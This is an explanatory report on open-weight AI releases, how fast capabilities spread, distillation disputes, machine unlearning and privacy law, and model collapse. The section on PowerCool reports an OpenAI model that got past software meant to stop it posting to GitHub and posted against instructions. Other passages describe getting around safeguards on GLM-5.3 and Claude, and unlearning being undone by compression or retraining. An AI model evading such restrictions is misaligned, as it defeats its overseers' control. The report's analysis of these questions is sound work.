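A developer can also release a model in stages, for example first to selected testers, then to customers through a hosted service, and finally to everyone as a download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that each step towards openness should depend on evidence of safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

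Releasing a model in stages helps only if someone uses the stages to look for the right problems. Stable Diffusion went through a test period, but there are no reports that its testers tried to make sexual images of real people. LLaMA's leak shows the danger of giving testers the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's servers during a trial, so that the rest is useless by itself. But this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

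Developers seldom report taking such precautions. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators and wrote to the developers. None mentioned staged access, and only two mentioned filtering sexual content out of the training data. One of those two is now the leading open model for sexual videos, so its filter cannot have done much to prevent that use. The researchers read only English documents, and some developers may have done more than they disclosed.

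Kamachee and colleagues argue that a company's caution still matters after a rival has published an unsafe model, because convenience affects how many people use such models. They cite research on film and music piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though determined people could still find the copies. Many people who make sexual images of others are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort may put them off. It is less likely to deter a skilled group planning a cyberattack, which needs only one good copy and has a strong incentive to find it.

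### The benefits of open weights

Outsiders can study a published model closely. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in 2025, independent researchers could do safety work on a system close to the best of its time. Businesses can also adapt an open model to their own needs and rely less on a few large providers, which makes it harder for those providers to dominate the market.

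Some of these benefits exist because nobody can recall the weights. A scientist can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. A hospital that builds a tool on an open model can keep using it even if a provider changes its prices or retires the model, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

The benefits of open-weight models are hard to value. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission study's estimate that open science contributes €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economic output, and another study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run. Neither study measured open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. Weighing the benefits against the harms therefore requires guessing at both.

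### From copies to harm

Downloads are the easiest thing to count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts total downloads of leading open language models at 2.04 billion by March 2026. But automated programs inflate this total by downloading the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may use it to serve millions of customers.

A copy can also survive long after most people have stopped using it. Lambert and Brand report figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the text that went through the ten most popular open models there. A year later, none of Meta's models was in the top ten, so their share was zero. Users had switched to better models, although they could still download Llama.

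Abusers have kept using old image models for longer. Cui and colleagues used commercial detection software to guess which model had made each fully synthetic image on the forum they studied. It attributed 42.4% of them to the Stable Diffusion family, more than three years after the family's first release. The software makes mistakes, but this is better evidence of continuing harm than download counts.

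Most use leaves no public trace. Hawkins and colleagues note that data from the sharing sites cannot show how many sexual images people have made, because people make them on their own computers. One download might lead to no images or to thousands. Reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children come closer to measuring harm. Those involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. These reports cover hosted models as well as open ones, and offences other than making images. Some of the rise may also reflect more diligent reporting.

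The gap is even wider for altered language models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* cites an earlier study in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. A model that complies may not help the user, since its answer may be wrong or the user might have found it in a library.

Judging a release also requires estimating what would have happened without it. People might have used another open model, a hosted one such as Grok, or ordinary photo-editing software. Open models have often trailed the best closed ones by only months, so another developer might soon have published something similar. Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion suggests that publishing the weights made a large difference, but the two models also had different training data, and one comparison can't separate the effects.

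Even if Stability AI only did a year early what others would have done, people made sexual images during that year that they would not otherwise have made. The women in them would have had one more year without such images, and some might never have become targets.

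## Time lags in the spread of AI techniques

An ability can spread without anyone leaking a file. Developers may publish a method, on purpose or by accident. Rivals who only hear that something is possible may work out their own way of doing it (*independent replication*). They may also train their own model on the answers of another developer's model (*distillation*).

Researchers track the spread of AI techniques mainly through time lags, such as the months between a closed model reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it. These lags are good evidence of how soon an ability becomes widely available, but it is hard to infer from them why it spread.

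### A method posted by mistake

PowerCool is the training method that OpenAI's long-running model posted against instructions. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and the *learning rate* controls how large those steps are. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of training, and PowerCool lowers it along a particular curve. The contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, rewards whoever trains a small language model in the fewest steps.

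Under the contest's rules, entries should be submitted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. According to OpenAI, its model spent an hour finding a hole in the software meant to keep it from posting there, whereas earlier models had given up. Six later records cite the entry, ranging from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set one of them while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the contest. Claude had read the entry and credited the method in its own submission.

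These citations are unusually good evidence that a publication caused later use, but weaker evidence of how much the method mattered. The first of the six records presumably used PowerCool already, so the further saving of 140 steps, or almost 5%, probably came from refinements and other ideas. Another contestant might also have found the same curve within weeks, since many adjust the same settings.

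Methods are harder to contain than model weights. A large model's files can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but a learning-rate formula fits on a line or two, and anyone who has read it can use it without keeping a copy.

### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, or rewarding a model for good results, and that o1 did better when it had longer to think. But the company did not publish the details of its training method. It also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

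The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of a stronger model, R1, and a paper on how it trained the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the closed models. A January 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

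In the central experiment in DeepSeek's paper, researchers gave an ordinary language model problems whose answers a program could check. They rewarded it for correct answers in a set format and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its accuracy on problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, close to the 74.4% of an early version of o1.

Cheap reproductions followed within weeks. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, spent less than $30 on computing to teach a small model to check and revise its own attempts at a number puzzle. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a larger model, s1, in 26 minutes on 16 chips, using 1,000 questions and the reasoning that one of Google's models had written out for each.

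Both groups repeated only part of the work behind R1. Pan's model learned only narrow puzzles, and s1 started from a strong model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and released. The low prices cover only the last step, which became cheap because others had paid for the earlier steps and published the results.

It is hard to tell how much o1 helped DeepSeek. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, described its own reasoning model on the day R1 came out, so several laboratories were evidently pursuing the same idea. But they had all seen o1, and a laboratory that knows an approach works can put its money into that approach instead of spreading it over several that might fail, even if it doesn't know the method. If DeepSeek's accusers are right, R1 was also not purely a replication.

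### Accusations of distillation

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. A year later it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy customer might have, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

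In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. They named six Chinese firms in a joint cybersecurity advisory and called distillation the core of those firms' strategy. They said that DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, and that the firms sent requests through resellers to hide where the requests came from. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

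None of the three firms Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the company's claims, but DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation about R1. In an exchange with reviewers that Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included some AI-written text.

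China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a widespread and legitimate method, but objects to the use of false accounts and the breach of its terms. After US officials accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model in July, some independent researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the company's own innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

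Anthropic and OpenAI are in the best position to count suspicious traffic on their own systems, but they also compete with the firms they accuse. Even an exact count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from them. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the disputed answers, which only the accused firms could do.

A rival could probably get some benefit from relatively few answers. DeepSeek made a set of smaller reasoning models by training existing ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. If Anthropic had blocked 95% of those 16 million exchanges, 800,000 would still have got through. Many would have been useless for training, and the rival needs a capable model to start from. Still, better detection seems more likely to make distillation slower and more expensive than to end it.

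### How far open models trail

Raschka measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of abilities and finding the first day that a publicly available closed model scored as well. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag about twice as long in October, using an index of cybersecurity skills compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157 and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

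The estimates of three months and of six or seven months differ partly because they were made at different times. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka measured the lag a month after that release, and Epoch AI measured it about three weeks before. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, which Moonshot had planned for the end of July. If no better open model had appeared by mid-October, the general lag would have been about 170 days, close to the cybersecurity figure. But GLM-5.3 appeared in that time, so the true lag may have been shorter.

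Open models may also be weaker at some kinds of work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cybersecurity tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Long attacks require a model to keep to a plan over dozens of steps, and a model that is good at each kind of step can still lose track of the plan.

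Public tests can make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on the published questions. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own general estimate, an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, may be too low.

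That estimate also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if the closed model is not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. This does not explain the cybersecurity figure, though, because Raschka's stricter rule would still lead back to April, about six months before Barry's comparison.

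Other estimates fall in between. The Decoder reports a lag of 5.7 months for cyberattack skills, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is mixed. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had fallen from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months, but Epoch AI's general average rose from three months to four. Most of these comparisons measure the lag from a closed model's release, so open models are further behind the leading companies' unreleased models.

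### Secrecy as delay

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI's index likewise places GLM-5.3 only a little below Mythos Preview.

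Secrecy thus gave defenders about five months, and a vulnerability fixed in that time stays fixed after attackers get a similar model. But someone has to write the fix and users have to install it, and a published fix can show attackers where the vulnerability was. Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

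A delay in the spread of a technique helps people less when they cannot use the time to prepare. People cannot install an update that protects their photographs from image generators, so they are safe from a new technique only until it spreads.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find problems. AISI notes that some safety research, including part of its own, requires a model's weights, although AISI can test closed models in other ways. An outside researcher was able to find child sexual abuse material in the training dataset LAION-5B because it was public.

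That kind of checking has become harder even for open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models that disclose their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Companies have commercial and legal reasons not to disclose their data, so safety policy probably explains little of this fall. The change is still bad for the public, since nobody can recall these models and outsiders can check less of what went into them.

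### Whether early releases cause the spread

Suppose a leading company releases a system in January and a rival matches it in June. If the rival started only after seeing the system, postponing the release by six months would have held the rival back until December. If the rival was already working along the same lines, it would have finished in June anyway, a month before the postponed release. The lag is five months in both cases, so it doesn't show how much a delay would slow the rival.

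Mythos Preview does not clearly show whether rivals need access to a leading model to catch up with it. Few outsiders could use it, so rivals would have struggled to distil it, yet Z.ai came close to matching it within months. This suggests that access is unnecessary. But on 23 April OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5, which had almost as high a cybersecurity score, and Z.ai could have learned from that model's answers. Every laboratory also knew from Anthropic's announcement that a model like Mythos Preview was possible.

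Dated records from inside the rival companies would be better evidence, because they could show when each project began and what its staff knew at the time. Without such records, researchers could compare many abilities that developers released openly with many that they announced but held back, and see which spread faster. They would have to allow for difficulty, since developers may hold back the abilities that are hardest to reproduce.

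## Experiments on removing personal data from models

When the publisher of LAION-5B cleaned the image dataset, models already trained on it did not change. Similarly, a company can delete someone's personal data from its files in minutes, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it, and nobody can look up the responsible weights like a row in a database.

*Machine unlearning* methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Evidence on whether they work comes mainly from laboratory experiments, most of them on models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

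### How models hold personal data

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in its training text. A model has *memorised* a passage if it can reproduce the passage because its training text included it.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested Pythia, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. They confirmed by hand 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in the data. They then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text just before each detail and checked whether it continued with that exact detail. The largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% of the details, including almost 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest, with about a fortieth as many weights, reproduced 2.7%. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports a similar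 rate for email addresses, 16%, from GPT-J, another open model.

These tests are better at measuring what a model has memorized than what a stranger could extract from it, because anyone who has the text leading up to a phone number can probably find the number in the same document.

Some of the successes may also be guesses. A model can often work out a person's email address from their name and employer without having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in 32 languages in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*. Their largest model reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, mostly when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number one or two digits away from the phone number. Without those cases, the rate was close to zero. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends also running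 every such test on similar text that the model never saw, to measure how much it can guess. Subramani and colleagues made no such comparison, but they also used different models and data from Luo, Chen and colleagues, so guessing may not explain the whole gap between 20% and 1%.

Commercial models memorise text too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, and 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to get around any. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A famous novel exists in many copies online, so these results are weak evidence about whether models memorise private details that appear once or twice. The study does show that a provider's safeguards can hide memorised text without removing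 it.

A model can also store a fact without storing any particular sentence that states it, because many weights contribute a little to each answer. This makes single facts hard to remove. If a model no longer identifies a girl's father but still identifies her brother and the brother's father, anyone can deduce the missing fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on 55 facts about family relationships. None of the methods removed at least 80% of what needed to be removed while keeping at least 80% accuracy on everything else.

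Language models can sometimes reveal personal information about people whose data they weren't trained on. *SPARC* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Robin Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal attributes from the posts of 520 real Reddit users, without relying on memorised text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that identified pseudonymous Hacker News users with high precision, a task that would take a human investigator hours. Deleting these users' data from the training set would do little to protect them, because the system works from what they have posted online.

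### A definition of unlearning

Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the data, so the same data can produce many different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only to methods that aim at this standard:

distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of models trained on D without F

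A method that meets it performs *exact unlearning*. Nobody could then tell, even statistically, whether a model had unlearned F or had never seen it. *Approximate unlearning* allows a small difference. In one common version, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose S is the set of models that give out a certain phone number when asked, ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. If 1% of retrained models would hit on the number by luck, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models may give it out.

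A model that refuses every question about a person does not meet this definition, since a model that had never seen the person's data would still answer some of them. Yoon and colleagues found that many tests of unlearning only check whether the model fails to give the expected answer, so a refusal gets the top score. A refusal may be enough for someone who just wants a chatbot to stop repeating an old address, but it gives less protection if other people can alter the model, because they may be able to undo the refusal.

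### Retraining in pieces

The simplest way to unlearn data exactly is to delete it and train again from scratch, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that reduces the retraining needed. The developer splits the data into *shards*, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. Each record goes into only one shard, so deleting it affects only one model. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in *slices* and saves the model before adding each one. Retraining can start from the last version saved before the deleted record was added.

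Suppose a company has a million records and ordinary training reads each one ten times, for 10 million readings in all. The company splits the records into 20 shards of 50,000 and divides each shard into 50 slices.

| Method | Readings needed to delete one record | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 10,000,000 | 100% |
| Retrain one shard | 500,000 | 5% |
| Shard with slices, record in the first slice | 500,000 | 5% |
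| Shard with slices, average | About 337,000 | 3.4% |
| Shard with slices, record in the last slice | About 20,000 | 0.2% |

The figures with slices use Bourtoule and colleagues' assumptions that each slice gets the same number of passes and that slicing leaves the total training time unchanged. With R slices, the average cost is (2R + 1) ÷ 3R of the cost of retraining the whole shard. Slicing therefore saves less than a third of that cost, and most of the saving comes from the shards.

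The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. Eight simultaneous requests affect 20 × (1 − 0.95⁸), or about 6.7, of the 20 shards on average, and a hundred would affect nearly all of them. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments, the method handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but the method can't then remove any of those other images from the model.

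Large language models resemble the harder case because they need vast amounts of text to work well. One person may also appear in hundreds of documents. If 200 documents about someone are spread randomly across 20 shards, deleting them will almost certainly require retraining on every shard.

Even perfect unlearning of one person's data can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text that contained email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron, each appearing once. They sent the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it produced from the training text, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model stopped producing the deleted addresses but produced others it hadn't before. It took four rounds before the same prompts yielded no more addresses. Repeating the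 training without deleting anything exposed fewer new addresses, so chance alone doesn't explain the result. The newly exposed addresses seem to have been close to being memorised from the start.

A company that removes one person's data on request may thus expose the address of someone who made no request. The company can test for this before releasing the retrained model, but Borkar and colleagues warn that different prompts might still extract more personal data.

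### Removed knowledge that came back

Because exact unlearning takes so much computation, most researchers working on language models use approximate methods. They typically train the finished model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text while preserving its other abilities. This takes little computation, and the model often passes tests given immediately afterwards.

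Many of these successes disappeared when researchers compressed the models. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. At four bits, a weight can take only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models altered by methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits.

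Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. If the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3 and the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) found that standard methods made many changes so small that over 99.9% of weights rounded to the same four-bit value before and after unlearning.

Later work confirmed that compressing a model can restore knowledge it was trained to forget, though the amount varies. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that models trained to forget a set of news articles retained about 13% of the knowledge before four-bit compression and 54% after it. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) compared seven unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion weights. Eight-bit compression did no harm, but no method achieved strong forgetting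 that survived four-bit compression while keeping the model useful.

Further training can also bring knowledge back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning to a set of facts that could not be inferred from one another, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights. This can happen unintentionally. Borkar and colleagues found that a model that had stopped producing certain email addresses produced them again after it was trained on text with similar names.

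The strongest positive results come from methods designed to withstand compression. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model's score for knowledge of deleted news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after four-bit compression, while its score for deleted books fell from 30.9 to 25.5. *KUDA* (2026) found that deleted knowledge did not consistently return at eight or four bits, though the method made the model somewhat less useful in general. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) proposes concentrating the changes in the few weights that matter most for a fact, so that each change is large enough to survive rounding.

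These results suggest that engineers can largely solve the compression problem. Resisting deliberate retraining is harder, because someone retraining a model can keep trying. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain and users routinely compress. A provider that hosts its own model can test the compressed version before using it, and nobody else can retrain the model.

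### The right to erasure

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. According to *SoK* (2025), these include cases where a company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. A company that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about the request.

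In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed the open question of whether a model itself counts as personal data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's training data from it, by any means people are reasonably likely to use, is insignificant "for any data subject".

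The rates close to zero that Luo and colleagues found don't show that a model passes this demanding test, because they are averages, and an average can be close to zero even when a model reliably gives out one person's phone number. The board also noted that regulators might judge a public model differently from an internal one, because an unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods.

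If a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can fine the company or order it to erase that data. Where this isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would remedy the violation. Another company that uses the model should check whether the developer built it lawfully. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original violation should not affect its later use.

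The opinion therefore gives developers a reason to make personal data unrecoverable. It leaves regulators to decide case by case what evidence is enough. The compression experiments show how a model could pass an audit in one format and fail it in another.

### Orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to destroy entire models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data about Facebook users. The FTC ordered it to delete algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo-storage company Everalbum 90 days to delete any models it had developed using improperly obtained user data. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, an FTC commissioner called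 this "an important course correction" because the agency had previously let violators keep such technology.

Destroying a model avoids the technical problem of unlearning. It also takes away much of what the company gained, so it may deter other companies more than a small fine would. It is a blunt remedy for a large general-purpose model, though, because every user would lose the model over a fraction of its data.

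Deletion can also come very late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photographs to Clarifai, a company that trained facial-recognition models on them. Clarifai said in April 2026 that it had deleted 3 million photographs and the models trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). It told a member of Congress that it had not shared the data with third parties (PetaPixel, *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos*, 2026). If so, the deletion may be nearly complete, but the public has only the company's statements as evidence, and the models were in use for up to 12 years.

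Law360 reports that the FTC's settlement with OkCupid ordered no deletion and no payment, and that an FTC commissioner said a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Deletion was common in the agency's privacy settlements under its previous chair, Lina Khan, and may now become rarer.

None of these remedies follows copies automatically.

| Remedy | The company's own data and model | Weights that others have downloaded | Outputs that others have saved |
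|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure request under the GDPR | Can cover the dataset, and a model that is not anonymous | The developer may have to notify recipients, who have their own duties | If the company made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform others |
| Order from a European regulator | Can cover part of the dataset, all of it, or the model | Needs action against each company that runs a copy | Needs action against each holder |
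| FTC deletion order | Can cover the data and every model built from it | Binds only the companies named in the order | Binds only the companies named in the order |

A regulator can pursue a known business that runs a downloaded model, but it has little chance of finding every private person with a copy, and those outside its jurisdiction can ignore the regulator.

### Exposed and retained chats

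People also give chatbots a lot of personal information directly. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some about users' health and relationships. Users who created a link to share a chat could tick a box that let search engines find it, and some had evidently not understood what this meant. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages from their results. 404 Media reported that a researcher had by then collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button had published them without warning users.

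OpenAI's fix quickly stopped further disclosure, and removing the search results made the exposed chats harder to find. Neither step could retrieve the researcher's copy or make anyone forget what they had read. Similarly, if a model reveals a phone number, the provider can block the number with a filter the same day, without unlearning, but anyone who has already written it down still has it.

Legal obligations sometimes prevent deletion. OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence of copying. The order covered most ordinary users, who had no part in the dispute, though it exempted some business customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September,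 but it had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

Keeping the logs does not disclose them, and they could still be deleted when the litigation ends, but until then they remain exposed to theft and further court orders. The magistrate judge later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. A protective order limits who may see the chats. But Lermen and colleagues' system also identified people from pseudonymous interviews with an Anthropic chatbot, so removing names may not be enough to hide the users if the chats leak.

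## Simulations and measurements of AI text on the web

OpenAI replaced the first model behind ChatGPT long ago, but much of the text people published with it is still online, usually without a label. Developers collect training data from the web, so they can end up training a weak model's successors on its writing.

### How models degrade

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) explains that rare things disappear first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 pages written by the previous one. Even if every model matches the proportions in its training data perfectly, the chance that a batch never mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.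 If that happens, no later model in the chain can learn about the disease.

Real models add errors of their own, because they are too simple to represent the data exactly or because training finds an imperfect fit. A model loses the rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse its output is far less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then had each generation write the training text for the next. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. When later generations received none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, still far better than the model's score of 115 before any fine-tuning. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original, performance declined only slightly. The generated text looks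 worse than a reader might expect from the scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues call these defects "irreversible". That is true of a chain of models whose developers no longer have the original data, but a developer who still has it can discard the bad model and train another.

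### Keeping the original data

On the web, new text usually adds to old text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of this by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors rose when each model learned only from the previous model's stories, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger datasets don't fully explain this, since models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

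The "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed starting set, whoever wrote it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. With d inputs, T data points per generation and random noise of variance σ², the first model's error is

base = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1)

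After n generations, the error is

- base × n if each generation's data replace the last
- base × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The table gives the error as a multiple of the base. Its middle column covers the case where developers discard the old data but generate more synthetic data each time.

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything |
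|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data limits error because the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data. Its noise therefore moves the model a tenth as far as it would if the model were trained on that batch alone, which adds a hundredth as much squared error.

A bounded error can still be much larger than the error from training on real data alone. If all ten batches had been real, the error would have fallen to about 0.1 times the base, and the model trained on the mixture has over 15 times that error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

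The ceiling also depends on the errors being random. If every model is biased in the same direction, for example towards common phrases, the same arithmetic gives a total drift after ten generations of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or 1.93 times the bias of one generation. If the data were replaced each generation, the drift would be 9 times that bias. Keeping all the data therefore slows the drift a lot, but the drift still has no upper limit. Something similar may have happened when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on faces. Even with all the data kept, errors rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

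Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger of model collapse is. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as highly sensitive to even minimal amounts of synthetic data, whereas *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which regularly adding fresh real data prevents it. They disagree partly because they define the term differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of "model collapse" in the literature, including runaway error and the amplification of earlier models' quirks.

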